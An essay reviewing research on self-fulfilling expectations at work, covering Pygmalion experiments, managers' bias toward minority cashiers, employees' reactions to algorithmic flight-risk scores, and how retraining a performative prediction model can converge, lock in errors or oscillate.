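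A later experiment with squad leaders avoided the ethical problem by trying to prevent low expectations instead of creating them. The leaders knew their soldiers' real scores on a fitness test. The researchers told 17 randomly chosen leaders that a low score was not a sign of ineptitude, and gave another 17 no guidance on what the scores meant. Low scorers whose leaders received the guidance improved more on the next test than low scorers in the other squads, and kept their lead on the test after that. They were also more satisfied and rated their leaders more favourably. The usual rebound after a bad score cannot explain the difference, because it would have happened in both groups.

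This experiment resembles a flight-risk dashboard more than the boot-camp study does, because the scores were real and half the leaders had to interpret them alone. It suggests that even a valid score can hold people back if their supervisor reads too much into it, and that a short explanation may help. It doesn't prove that seeing the scores harmed anyone, because the explanation may have raised the leaders' expectations above what they would have been without a test.

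### Can managers learn to expect more?

An employer cannot keep lying to its managers about their staff, but it could try to teach them to expect more of everybody. Eden, Geller and colleagues (2000), in *Implanting pygmalion leadership style through workshop training*, tested this in seven field experiments. They started with a one-day workshop and expanded it into a three-day programme with practice exercises, planning and follow-up sessions. They found little evidence that it influenced either the leaders or the people they led. The average correlation between training and outcomes was 0.13, which corresponds to

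*d* = 2 × 0.13 / √(1 − 0.13²) ≈ 0.26

or less than a quarter of the average effect in the larger meta-analysis. Most of the outcomes were answers to questionnaires, and only three of the seven experiments measured performance at all.

Eden later had one success. Eden and Sulimani (2013), in *Pygmalion Training Made Effective*, gave six randomly chosen anti-aircraft gunnery instructors a one-day workshop, while eight others attended a workshop on communication. The first group's trainees did better on written examinations and performance tests. But with only 14 instructors, one or two exceptional teachers could account for much of the difference. The workshop also stressed trainees' confidence in their equipment, so the study did not test the effect of expectations alone.

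The false labels may have worked better because they gave instructors specific information about a named person and seemed to come from experts. Managers in the workshops were asked to be more hopeful about people in general, including some they had already given up on. A flight-risk score is more like the labels, so the workshops' failure is weak evidence that scores will be harmless.

### Biased managers in French supermarkets

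In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied beliefs that managers already held. They followed 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain and compared how the same cashier worked on days with different managers. About 28 percent had names of North African or Sub-Saharan African origin, and the study classes them as minority workers.

The cashiers were assigned to shifts with different managers almost at random. They were on six-month contracts and, unlike their senior colleagues, could not ask for particular shifts. A computer program set their schedules to match expected demand. Minority cashiers were no more or less likely than others to work with biased managers, and the shifts they shared with those managers were no busier, earlier or later than other cashiers' shifts.

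Glover and colleagues measured managers' bias with an implicit association test. The managers sorted French and North African names, along with words such as "reliable" and "incompetent", to the left or right of a screen as fast as they could. A manager who sorts faster when North African names share a side with the negative words presumably associates the two. By the usual thresholds, 66 percent of the managers had a moderate to severe bias against North African names, and only 9 percent had little or none.

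Biased managers might simply be worse managers. Glover and colleagues therefore looked at whether minority cashiers' work suffered more than other cashiers' work when the manager was more biased. In simplified form, they estimated

*y* = β₁(minority × bias) + β₂(bias) + δ + other factors

where *y* is a cashier's performance on a given day, and δ allows for how well that cashier usually works. β₂ captures anything about biased managers that affects all cashiers. β₁ is the additional effect on minority cashiers, which the table shows for a manager whose bias is one standard deviation greater.

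| Outcome | Average for all cashiers | Additional effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | Up 1.0 percentage point |
| Time worked, compared with the schedule | About equal | Down 3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | Down 0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | Up 1.2 seconds |

The effect on absence is large for such a rare event, and it could have put the cashiers' jobs at risk, because repeated absence was one of the few grounds for dismissing them. The effect on scanning speed is only about 1.5 percent. Minority cashiers worked less time mainly because they were less likely to stay on after their shift, and they may not have had the choice, since managers asked people to stay. Glover and colleagues estimate that the bias cost minority cashiers about 2.5 percent of their pay. The cashiers also scanned more slowly for the rest of the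 week after a day with a more biased manager, rather than working harder to make up for it.

None of this shows up in average performance. Over all shifts, minority cashiers served about 2 percent more customers than their colleagues, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With unbiased managers, they served 9 percent more. That figure is rough because only about a tenth of the shifts were with unbiased managers, but it suggests that the chain was hiring minority cashiers who were better than their records showed.

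### Less contact, not more hostility

Biased managers seem to have avoided minority cashiers rather than mistreated them. In a telephone survey after their contracts ended, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks. They said biased managers were less likely to send them to clean, the job cashiers liked least. Hostile managers would probably have assigned them more cleaning, but avoidance would explain why they got less, because telling someone to close a register and start cleaning requires a conversation.

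The direct evidence on contact is weaker. Glover and colleagues asked cashiers how well they remembered each manager, and took a poor memory of a manager as a sign that the manager had rarely spoken to the cashier. Minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager who was one standard deviation more biased, a marginally significant result. Cashiers scanned about 1.5 more items per minute with managers they remembered, but they may have remembered those managers because the work had gone well. The effect of bias on scanning falls by only a quarter when the analysis is limited to days with managers the cashier remembered. Lack of contact is a plausible explanation and fits the spa-chain experiment, in which conversations with managers reduced quitting, but it may not explain the whole effect.

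The test also measures managers' associations rather than their predictions of how well a particular cashier would work. People who take such tests twice often get different scores, and Glover and colleagues calculate that, because of this unreliability, the true effects could be almost twice as large as the ones they measured. Managers took the test an average of 17 months after the shifts in the study, so taking it couldn't have changed how they treated these cashiers. However, earlier experiences with minority workers might have shaped their scores. Glover and colleagues think this unlikely but say they cannot rule it out.

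The study shows that managers' beliefs can affect cashiers' daily work. It doesn't show whether those beliefs affect who stays, because it had no data on which cashiers received a longer contract.

### From low expectations to quitting

Sabat, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Pygmalion in the Pipeline*, tried to extend this research from performance to resignation. They surveyed new employees at a financial company, mostly call-centre staff, along with their managers. In the first week, managers rated how capable each new employee was. Three months later, the employees rated their own ability and their satisfaction with their supervisor, and two months later they rated their prospects at the company. The company then reported who had resigned over roughly the next year.

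The analysis covers 228 people. In the first week, managers rated Black and Hispanic employees slightly lower than white employees, even after adjustment for how capable the employees felt at the start. Among employees dissatisfied with their supervisor, those with lower ratings from their manager were less confident three months later. Less confident employees saw less of a future at the company, and those who saw less of a future were more likely to resign.

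Sabat and colleagues found that each link was statistically significant, but their estimate of the total effect of race on resignation through these steps was close to zero and not significant. About 57 percent of the Black and Hispanic employees resigned, compared with 44 percent of the white employees, but in a sample this small that gap could be due to chance. The signs of some reported coefficients also seem to contradict their written description.

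The study shows how a manager's low opinion could lead an employee to resign, but it is weak evidence that this happened. Nobody assigned the managers' opinions at random, and managers may have noticed signs that an employee would struggle. Sabat and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be definite about what caused what, and that the managers may have judged accurately. The final sample is also only a tenth of the 2,303 new employees the company invited to take part, and people who left early were more likely to drop out of the surveys.

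### Are most expectations simply accurate?

The psychologist Lee Jussim has long argued that researchers exaggerate the power of expectations. According to Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect*, he holds that people's everyday expectations of others are mostly accurate because they rest on real evidence, such as past results. In his view, expectations predict performance mainly because they are accurate, and self-fulfilment adds only a modest amount.

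Suppose a manager expects one cashier to scan 20 items a minute and another to scan 17, and both do. If they would have scanned 19.8 and 17.2 items under a manager with no expectations, then 2.6 items of the 3-item gap come from real differences between the cashiers, and only 0.4 from the manager's influence. An experiment that labels workers at random removes the real differences, so any remaining gap is due to the label. Such an experiment shows that expectations *can* affect performance, but not how much they usually do.

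The limited evidence on new employees is consistent with Jussim's view but leaves room for some self-fulfilment. Chen and Klimoski (2003), in *The impact of expectations on newcomer performance in teams*, followed 70 newcomers to high-tech project teams for two months. Teams expected more of newcomers with more experience, which is a sensible basis for a forecast. But the results also fitted a model in which expectations affected performance through the work newcomers received and how their colleagues treated them.

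Defenders of the Pygmalion effect reply that experiments have repeatedly confirmed it, and that an effect can be small on average but large for some people. The meta-analyses support the second point, since the effect was larger for people whose leaders had expected little of them. The French supermarkets are a counterexample to the claim that expectations are accurate. Most managers there associated North African names with poor work, but minority cashiers did at least as well as their colleagues overall and better under unbiased managers.

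Accuracy is also a poor defence of an expectation if people measure it after the expectation has had its effect. In the late 1980s, IBM Australia chose about 5 percent of its young staff as future leaders. About twenty years later, one of them was running IBM Australia and another the country's largest telephone company. O'Keeffe, who recalls the scheme from the inside, suspects that many of those chosen succeeded because the company expected them to. He may be right, but the company may also have been good at spotting talent, and there is no comparison group to help separate the two explanations.

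Even so, Jussim's objection is a strong reason not to apply the boot-camp results directly to flight-risk scores. Eden and Shani assigned their labels without regard to the soldiers' ability, so a label could contradict what an instructor would otherwise have thought. A real score uses facts that a manager often already knows, such as Maria's long commute, so it will usually change the manager's mind less.

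### Would a score have more influence than an impression?

The influence of a score depends on how much it changes the manager's mind and how much that change affects the employee. Suppose a manager thinks an employee's chance of resigning is *m* and then sees a score of *s*. If the manager gives the score a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, the new estimate is *m* + *w*(*s* − *m*). If each point of change in the estimate alters the employee's real chance of resigning by *b* points, then

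*p*₁ − *p*₀ = *b* × *w* × (*s* − *m*)

Suppose Maria's manager had put her chance of leaving at 10 percent and gives her score of 30 percent a weight of one half. The manager's estimate rises to 20 percent. If *b* is 0.2, that 10-point increase raises Maria's real chance of leaving by 2 points. If the manager had already estimated 30 percent, the score would have no effect. If managers respond to higher risk with help, *b* is negative and the score is self-defeating. This is a simplification, because a score can also change a manager's behaviour without changing their estimate, for instance by giving them an excuse.

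No experiment seems to have given some managers a percentage and others the same opinion in a colleague's words, so the evidence on *w* is indirect. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined 18 experiments in which researchers gave teachers false information about pupils. The better the teachers already knew the pupils, the less effect the information had. This suggests that a score will influence a manager who is new to the team more than one who has worked with the employee for years.

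Experts do not always give a score much weight. The Wisconsin judge made much the same decisions with and without the risk scores. But the Swiss caseworkers responded to a forecast that was worse than their own guesses, perhaps because their supervisors could see it. If so, a score that supervisors can see can influence people in a way that a private impression doesn't, even if they think the score is wrong.

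A score can also last longer than a manager's impression and influence more managers. A manager's poor impression of Maria may fade after a few good weeks, but a score based on her age, commute and length of service would not reflect her good work. A cashier in the French stores might work for a biased manager on Monday and an unbiased one on Tuesday, but her score in a personnel system would be the same under both. Her next manager would also see it before meeting her, as the boot camp instructors did.

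## Do people move toward a score they are shown about themselves?

People playing an online game for small sums became more selfish after learning that a model had predicted they would be selfish, and a little more generous after learning that it had predicted they would be generous. Nobody seems to have tested whether employees who see their own flight-risk scores become more likely to resign. The closest evidence comes from students and online participants, and it mostly concerns money, effort and attitudes.

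A score that an employee sees can change what she does even if her manager treats her the same as before, unlike a label that only her manager sees.

### The investment game

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, recruited 566 people to play the borrower in a game with an investor. The investor starts with 10 units, worth 10 cents each, and either keeps them all or hands them all to the borrower. If the investor hands them over, the experimenters triple them, and the borrower can return anything from 0 to 30 units. The investor then profits only if the borrower returns more than 10. The investors were 25 people who had made their choices in an earlier pilot, so the borrowers were making decisions about real people's money.

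Before the game, the borrowers answered questions about themselves. A machine-learning model used 12 of the answers to predict whether each person would return more than 10 units. Bauer and Gill had trained the model on 1,048 earlier observations from a German university, and it was right 63 percent of the time on data held back for testing. They also built a rule that imitated the judgements of 35 researchers in psychology, economics and information systems, and told borrowers that its predictions came from human experts.

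The baseline group played without predictions. The other four groups learned of a prediction made by either the algorithm or the experts. For each source, borrowers in one group knew that the investor had seen the prediction before deciding whether to invest, and borrowers in the other knew that the investor had not.

Borrowers said how much they would return under each of the two possible predictions before they learned which one they had received. The real prediction determined which answer counted. Every borrower therefore also responded to a prediction that the model or the experts had not made, but nobody received a false score.

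The baseline group returned 12.15 units on average. The other groups returned these amounts:

| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | If it was "more than 10" | If it was "10 or less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

When the investor had seen the algorithm's prediction, a favourable prediction raised repayments by 11 percent and an unfavourable one cut them by 25 percent. Bauer and Gill used borrowers' answers to a survey question about returning favours to class them as inclined to repay or not. Nearly all of the change in repayments came from borrowers whose prediction contradicted this classification. Those classed as inclined to repay returned 31 percent less than similar people in the baseline group when the algorithm predicted that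 they would not repay, and those classed as not inclined returned 32 percent more when it predicted that they would. Predictions that matched the classification had no significant effect. The classification is rough, however, because in the baseline group it correctly identified who would return more than 10 units only 63 percent of the time.

The same model had an AUC of 0.567 in the baseline group and 0.603 in the group where borrowers and investors both knew the prediction. It scored higher in the second group only because people had moved toward its predictions.

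Bauer and Gill's question format may have exaggerated the effect. They asked participants what they would do under each of two opposite predictions, and people asked this way may well assume that their answers should differ. Earlier research supports the method in general, but no group in this experiment received just one score and then decided.

### Anchoring and excuses

Bauer and Gill propose two mechanisms. One is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first cue they receive. A borrower who reads "10 or less" may take it as a hint about what people normally return and not adjust far enough from it. Anchoring should happen whether or not the investor has seen the prediction.

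Moral wiggle room is uncertainty that gives someone an excuse to behave selfishly without feeling guilty. If an investor saw an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway, the borrower can conclude that the investor doesn't much mind losing the money. The borrower has this excuse only if the investor knew the prediction.

When only the borrower knew the algorithm's unfavourable prediction, repayments were 1.70 units below the baseline, which Bauer and Gill attribute to anchoring. When the investor knew it too, repayments fell by another 1.32 units, which they attribute to wiggle room. The evidence for the first drop is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the drop was only marginally significant across all borrowers, though it was clearer among those whom the prediction did not fit.

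Borrowers also guessed how much the investor expected back, and earned extra for a good guess. The average guess was 12.56 units in the baseline group, 9.14 when only the borrower knew of the algorithm's unfavourable prediction, and 5.79 when the investor knew as well. The guesses follow the same pattern as the repayments, as both mechanisms imply. But borrowers guessed after choosing how much to return, so some may have adjusted their guess to justify that choice.

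The results for human experts are harder to explain by expectations alone. When the investor had seen the experts' unfavourable prediction, borrowers guessed the investor expected only 6.37 units, but they still returned 12.03, about as much as borrowers with no prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw investing against expert advice as a kindness that deserved a reward. Borrowers thought investors would consider the experts right 73 percent of the time and the algorithm 64 percent, so ignoring the experts looked riskier to them. Investors actually rated the two about equally. Bauer and Gill also acknowledge that people may enjoy proving a human critic wrong more than proving an algorithm wrong.

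When the investor had not seen the prediction, whether it came from the algorithm or the experts made no significant difference. So the evidence doesn't show that people generally defer more to a machine's opinion of them than to a person's.

### Would employees react in the same way?

In the paper's workplace example, a manager hires a job applicant even though an algorithm predicts poor performance. The manager later tells the new employee about the prediction, and the employee works less hard. This is only an illustration. The participants were not employees, and they each made one anonymous decision and could keep at most $3.

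Bauer and Gill expect the effect to be stronger where people are freer to change the behaviour the score predicts, and where managers are freer to ignore the score. Contracts, monitoring and reputational risk should weaken it. A salaried researcher whose output is hard to measure could ease off after a poor forecast, while a cashier whose scanning speed is recorded could not do so for long. A poor model should also do more damage than a good one, because it gives more people an inaccurate score.

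Resigning is a much bigger step than keeping a few extra cents. Maria knows her own plans well, so a score of 30 percent might tell her nothing new. But it might make leaving seem normal for someone in her position. If her manager has seen the score too, she may feel less guilty about going, since her employer already half expects it. The game makes both reactions plausible, but no data on resignations support either.

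Repeated contact with her manager could move Maria toward her score or away from it. The manager might explain why she is still investing in Maria, which would remove some of the ambiguity that borrowers seem to have exploited, or she might say nothing and leave Maria to guess, perhaps for months.

### Telling people whether they might lead

The same question arises when companies tell staff about their potential. Steffens, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments on this in *How feedback about leadership potential impacts ambition, organizational commitment, and performance*. In the first, 249 people with work experience imagined that they were doing well in a job and that their team leader was about to move on. Some read that the leader had approached them as a possible successor. Others read that the leader had approached two colleagues instead and thought the participant was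 unlikely to become a leader. A control group read nothing about possible successors.

On a seven-point scale, commitment to the organisation averaged 5.9 among the likely leaders, 5.5 in the control group and 4.1 among the unlikely leaders. Ambition to lead averaged 5.9, 5.5 and 5.1. The likely leaders did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure, so most of the effect came from the unfavourable message. Companies typically consider only 5 to 20 percent of a cohort for such programmes, so a large majority would receive that message. But nobody in this experiment had lost a real promotion, and people are not always good at predicting how they would feel.

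The second experiment measured real effort. In teams of four, 264 students solved simple sums for two minutes. In most teams, the computer told two randomly chosen members that they had high potential to become the team's leader and the other two that they had low potential. Everyone then did the sums again. With other factors held constant, the "high potential" students solved about 3.6 more sums than the "low potential" ones, a difference of roughly 10 percent. Compared with a control group, the favourable label raised output by 2.2 sums, which was marginally significant, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 1.4, which was not significant. The labels had no effect on commitment or ambition, though students answered those questions near the end of the experiment, when they had little left to aim for.

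Steffens and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of feedback on motivation, but the labels also changed what students could win. The leader would decide how to divide a £4 bonus and could keep all of it. Students' ordinary pay stopped rising after ten correct answers, and they did not know how the computer would choose the leader. Those labelled "high potential" had a good reason to keep going, because solving more sums might win them the position. The computer did choose whichever of the two "high potential" students had solved more. The experiment is therefore more like the Washington teacher ratings, where a label came with consequences, than a bare forecast.

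Neither experiment measured quitting. Steffens and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Björkman and colleagues in which employees who believed they were in their company's talent pool were less inclined to leave. A survey at one point in time cannot show that the belief came first, and companies presumably avoid choosing people who seem likely to leave.

### When a favourable label backfires

Praise can set people up for disappointment. *The Double Edge Sword of "High Potential" Expectations* (Kotlyar, 2013) tested this on 477 business students who did number puzzles in small groups. After a practice round, the experimenter publicly congratulated two or three randomly chosen students in each group on their outstanding ability and said he expected them to finish in the top 10 percent. The others heard this but were not praised themselves. After each of the next three rounds, every student got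 made-up feedback that was always "above average" for some and always "below average" for the rest.

The label raised students' expectations of themselves from about 4.8 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. But the labelled students were less satisfied than the others with an "above average" result (3.7 against 4.4), presumably because it fell short of the top 10 percent. After repeated "below average" results, they were also less committed to continuing with the task (4.5 against 5.1). One of the two questions behind that measure was whether they had thought about quitting.

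Kotlyar also found that, after bad feedback, satisfaction fell much further among the labelled students. But the praise had raised their satisfaction about two points above the other group's beforehand, and the two groups' final levels did not differ significantly. The lower commitment is better evidence of harm, because the labelled students finished below the rest on that measure.

Nobody in the study had a job to lose, and Kotlyar did not test whether the students actually gave up. But the result fits the case of Chris, the drug company employee who resigned after executives took back his top rating. A favourable forecast may help until results stop supporting it, and then do harm. An employer that tells a recruit she has high potential should therefore think about what will happen when she gets an ordinary appraisal two years later.

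Such labels do not always have much effect. *The Effect of HiPo and NoPo Status and Feedback Purpose* (Arnold, 2025), a dissertation at George Washington University, compared people told they had high potential with people told they had none. The label did not affect their confidence in their abilities or the leadership outcomes in the study. But people told they had no potential were less willing to accept the feedback, whether it was meant to evaluate them or to help them develop. Rejecting a score is one way to avoid being anchored by it, which may explain why some unfavourable labels have little effect.

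### Reacting to a prediction nobody has revealed

People can also respond to a prediction without knowing what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The prediction is fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only box B.

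In the larger of the two main experiments, 15 percent of players gave up a guaranteed dollar by taking only box B when they believed that a random device had filled it. When they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, 42 to 45 percent did so, even though they had not seen the prediction and the AI had not really made one.

One of the follow-up scenarios resembles flight-risk scoring. A job candidate has finished interviewing with a company that makes offers only to people it expects not to interview elsewhere. After the company has made its decision, a second employer invites the candidate to an interview. Across this and two similar scenarios, 11 percent of people gave up the extra opportunity when there was no prediction, compared with 27 percent when an AI had made one and 37 percent when a human expert had. If employees reason the same way, knowing that their employer scores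 them for flight risk could discourage some of them from looking for other jobs, which would make a high score self-defeating. But these choices were imagined, and the paper does not give a separate overall figure for the interview scenario.

Naito and Shirado also had 201 people play five rounds with feedback. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 51 to 59 percent, mainly because people in the second group increasingly took both boxes. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it probably is one by the definition of *p*₁ and *p*₀. But the second group found box B empty every time, so they could have learned, without coming to believe in the AI, that taking only box B earned nothing. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy did not rise. The prediction changed behaviour through the payoffs attached to it,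 as a dismissal rule does.

### Pretending to be a flight risk

An employee who knows how a score works may try to change it, but for flight-risk scores this is still conjecture. *Solving the flight risk issue*, an HRZone article by Blumberg and Holdstock, warns that employees may feign flight risk but gives no example of anyone who has. *Turning Flight Risk into Opportunity*, a post from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute about Credit Suisse's attrition model, says that employees may work out how to game the system, but it gives no example either.

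Researchers have found that job applicants present themselves differently when they know an AI will assess them. University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes Akshat Lakhiwal's study of hundreds of online job seekers. Candidates admitted to exaggerating and deceptively embellishing considerably more when they knew an AI would evaluate their video interviews, and an analysis of the videos confirmed this. In one experiment in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, with 2,370 participants, people presented themselves as slightly more analytical to an AI than to a human assessor. The difference reversed when the researchers first asked them to write down why an algorithm might be able to consider emotion and intuition. The effects were very small, but they suggest that people adapt to what they think the assessor wants.

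How easily an employee could fake flight risk depends on the model's inputs. LinkedIn activity is very easy to fake. Absences and falling performance ratings are riskier, because an employee who skips work or lets her ratings slip may lose the pay rise she was hoping for. The English hospital trust's model would be much harder to game, since employees can't easily fake their age or length of service. Secrecy like Hewlett-Packard's would also make gaming difficult.

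How employees game the score should depend on what they think happens to people flagged as likely to leave. People will imitate leavers if flagged colleagues get pay rises, while those who really plan to go will imitate stayers if flagged colleagues lose training places. Successful imitation of a leaver would also make the employer's retention programme look more effective than it is. Suppose an employee with a 5 percent chance of resigning raises her score to 60 percent, gets a rise and stays. The employer will probably record that it prevented a resignation, although she was never likely to resign.

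### What this means for disclosure rules

According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that they use AI in high-stakes decisions. Telling people that a model exists is different from telling them their score, and Bauer and Gill's results apply mainly to telling people their score.

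Bauer and Gill do not argue for secrecy. People need to know about a score to challenge it, and an employee who loses a promotion because of a wrong address in her file has a strong claim to find out. Bauer and Gill suggest that organisations let people check and correct their data before the model uses it, which would prevent some wrong scores from reaching anyone. This is sensible, but it would help little with flight risk. Nothing suggests that clerical errors were the main reason for the hospital trust model's weak predictions. Even with perfect records, many committed employees would still get high scores because people with similar records often leave.

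They also suggest explaining that a score is only a probability, which might weaken anchoring, and explaining why a decision-maker went against it, which would remove an excuse. The experiment tested neither. The Association recommends telling candidates exactly what an AI evaluates. That could reduce pointless posturing in interviews, but if a flight-risk score is based on absences or LinkedIn activity, the same explanation would show employees how to fake it.

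A rule could instead give employees the right to know that their employer scores them, what data it uses and which decisions the score can affect, and to see their score on request. Employees could then challenge their scores without the employer telling every employee how likely they are to leave. If lawmakers prefer automatic disclosure, large employers could start it a year early for a randomly chosen half of their staff to test its effect on resignations.

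## What happens when a score is retrained on outcomes it influenced?

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling error fade, make it permanent, or leave the score swinging between two values. Which happens depends mostly on how sharply people's chance of quitting responds to the score. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, and no published study seems to follow a real flight-risk score through several rounds of retraining.

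Retraining is the usual remedy for distribution shift. If a rival laboratory opens nearby and more technicians start to leave, retraining the model on recent data will raise their scores to match. Retraining is less reliable when the score caused the shift, because the retrained model will change people's behaviour again.

### From a model to the data it produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the mathematics of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They use θ for the model's settings, such as how many points it adds to a score for each mile of commuting. The distribution map, *D*, links those settings to *D*(θ), the data that the employer will collect if it uses them, including who works there and who quits. Ordinary machine learning assumes that forecasts don't affect anyone, so *D*(θ) is the same for every θ.

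A loss, written ℓ, is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. With squared error, a common choice, a forecast of 30 percent costs (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the person quits and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if she stays. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from *D*(θ)

Here *Z* is one person's record and outcome. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the forecasts and the outcomes that the employer compares them with.

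An employer that retrains each year does something simpler. It takes the data that the current model θₜ produced and looks for the settings that would have fitted those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from *D*(θₜ)

A model is **performatively stable** if retraining it on the outcomes it influenced returns the same model. It is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a lower performative risk, meaning the average loss on the data that results from using the model. An employer can check for stability by refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check because the employer would have to know what data every other model would have produced (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare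 stable models to echo chambers, since the data an employer collects while using one never contradict it.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. The same arithmetic applies to a shop where half the cashiers quit each year. Suppose that without a score, 60 percent of cashiers with a long commute and 40 percent of those with a short one would quit. Suppose also that each point a score is above or below 50 percent moves the quit rate 0.2 points in the same direction. Retraining then settles at scores of 62.5 percent for long commutes and 37.5 percent for short ones, which match the quit rates. The optimal scores are about 66.7 and 33.3 percent, even though they would produce quit rates of about 63.3 and 36.7 percent.

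The optimal scores are too extreme, but they push the quit rates further from 50 percent, where outcomes are hardest to predict. This lowers the average squared error slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333. "Optimal" refers only to forecast accuracy, not to what is good for the cashiers or the shop.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

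ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The constant γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εβ/γ is below 1.

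In the simplest case, the model gives everyone in a group the same score and the loss is squared error. Then γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This means retraining converges if a one-point change in the score always changes the quit rate by less than one point.

The theorem also requires the loss to be well behaved, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. When all the conditions hold, the stable model is fairly close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* measures how much a change in a person's data can change the loss. If a score hardly influences anyone, a stable model therefore can't be far from the optimal one.

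The theory assumes that using the same model always produces the same data, whatever the employer did in earlier years. In real workplaces, the data also depend on what happened before. In the supermarket experiment, the chief executive's letter reduced quitting for months and then stopped working, and a reminder worked for only a few weeks. Similarly, an employee who missed a training course because of last year's score has still missed it when her score falls.

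The empirical support is also limited. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but simulated how borrowers reacted to the model.

### What can happen to a wrong score

A simple example is a large group of employees with identical records. The employer replaces anyone who leaves with someone similar, and each year it sets the group's score to the previous year's quit rate. The table shows what happens under three invented responses to the score.

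| Response to the score | First score | Quit rate in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit rate moves partway toward the score | 40% | 22% | 14.8% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Managers withdraw support above 25% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Managers withdraw support above 25% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Managers offer help above 25% | 40% | 15% | 40% | 15% | 40% |

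The first row uses a formula from Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*:

quit rate = α × score + (1 − α) × base rate

The base rate, 10 percent here, is the share who would quit if nobody used a score. The weight on the score, α, is 0.4. A mistaken first score of 40 percent leads to a quit rate of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22 percent. The employer retrains, the score falls to 22 percent, and the next quit rate is 14.8 percent. The error shrinks by 60 percent each round, as the theorem implies for a sensitivity of 0.4.

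However, the people who left in the meantime do not come back. The first year has 12 more resignations per 100 employees than it would have without the score, the second has 4.8 more and the third 1.9 more. Over all years the mistake causes about 20 extra resignations per 100 jobs, but an employer that looked only at the latest score would find nothing wrong with it.

A weight of 0.4 is probably high for a score that only a manager sees. In the earlier example, Maria's manager gave the score half the weight, and each point of change in the manager's estimate changed Maria's real chance of leaving by 0.2 points. If the manager's own estimate had started out correct, α would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and only a tenth of the error would remain after each round.

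Chan's formula is also optimistic because it assumes that a score equal to the base rate does no harm. Suppose instead that each percentage point of the score raises the quit rate by 0.4 points above the base rate of 10 percent, so that even a correct score causes some people to quit. Retraining still converges, but to a score of 16.7 percent. That score matches the actual quit rate, but almost 7 in every 100 employees quit each year because of it.

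### Two scores that both come true

In the second example, 10 percent of employees quit if their managers support them, and 30 percent quit if their managers don't. Managers withdraw support from anyone who scores above 25 percent. Employees who score 10 percent therefore keep their support and 10 percent of them quit, while those who score 30 percent lose it and 30 percent of them quit. Both scores are stable under retraining, and which one the employer ends up with depends only on the starting point.

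Two departments with identical staff could therefore have very different scores for years. Suppose one lost many people to a rival just before the employer introduced the score, so its first score was 28 percent. Its managers respond by withdrawing support, and 30 percent leave. Even if the rival closes the following month, the score will stay at 30 percent, and each year's resignations will seem to justify it, much like Merton's "reign of error".

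The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the quit rate jumps by 20 points when the score crosses 25 percent, which makes the sensitivity infinite. Perdomo notes that such cut-offs are common. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level.

A small team can sometimes regain support by chance. If each team of 20 has its own score, a team with an underlying quit rate of 30 percent has about a 42 percent chance of losing five people or fewer in a year, which lowers its score to 25 percent or less and restores its support. A team with a rate of 10 percent has only about a 1 percent chance of losing six or more people and, with them, its support. In a group of 1,000 with a single score, chance would almost never lower the score enough to restore support. A large employer would have to deliberately support some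 high-scoring people to find out that most of them would stay.

### A score that never settles

In the third example, help from managers reduces the share of employees who quit from 40 percent to 15 percent. Managers offer help to everyone who scores above 25 percent. The first score is 40 percent, so managers help and 15 percent quit. After the employer retrains the model, the score falls to 15 percent, so managers stop helping. The next year 40 percent quit, and the cycle starts again. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme version in which the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

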